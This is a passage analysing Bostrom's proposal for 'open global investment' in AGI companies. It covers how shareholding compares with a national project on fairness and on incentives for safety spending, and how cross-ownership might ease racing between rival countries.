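Bostrom prefers *open global investment*, in which AGI stays with private companies and people and governments worldwide can buy shares in them. The companies would have stronger internal oversight than usual and follow government safety rules. The host government would promise not to seize them or impose special punitive taxes. In one version, a single company gets subsidies and may buy its rivals, and no foreign country can own more than a set share, such as 20%.

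Bostrom argues that shareholding would be fairer than a national project. An American project would exclude almost 96% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. An American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares. Both distributions are extremely unequal, so the comparison is a better argument against a national project than for shareholding. A project run by the United Nations could be much more equal, but Bostrom doubts that powerful countries would agree to it in time.

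Wider ownership could narrow the gap between private and social return, because shareholders are also people who would live through a catastrophe. Suppose the owners include a tenth of the world's people and want the company to consider all their interests. They would count its profits along with a tenth of the customers' benefit and a tenth of the damage. In the running example, safety would then be worth

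0.08 × (20 + 8 + 40) = 5.44

to them, compared with 1.92 to the original developer. For the owners to accept a cost of 30, they would have to include about three-quarters of the world's people.

Even that assumes everyone's vote counts equally. Someone with 1% of the shares pays 1% of the cost of safety but suffers only one person's share of the harm, so they have nearly as much reason to economise on safety as a company that cares only about profit. Bostrom notes that the richest 1% own almost half the world's wealth. A company can separate votes from profits by issuing different kinds of share, but in his illustration the shares with the most votes could go to its founders. Large funds might push a little harder for safety, since they own parts of many other companies that a catastrophe would damage.

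So the private return would rise a little, and open global investment would still need rules and probably subsidies to produce expensive safety measures. Bostrom's plan includes government rules, but the promise not to impose special taxes could block a tax on catastrophic risk if a company argued that the tax was a disguised attempt to take its profits.

The more promising effect is on rival countries, which would have less reason to race against a company they partly owned. In Tan's winner-take-all example, going first is better than going second once AGI is worth more than 12.5. If each side owned 20% of the other's project, that threshold would rise to about 20.8. Bostrom concedes that shares alone wouldn't persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects today, partly because the United States might refuse to sell them its best systems. He thinks they might step back if it became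 overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extremely high risk of extinction.
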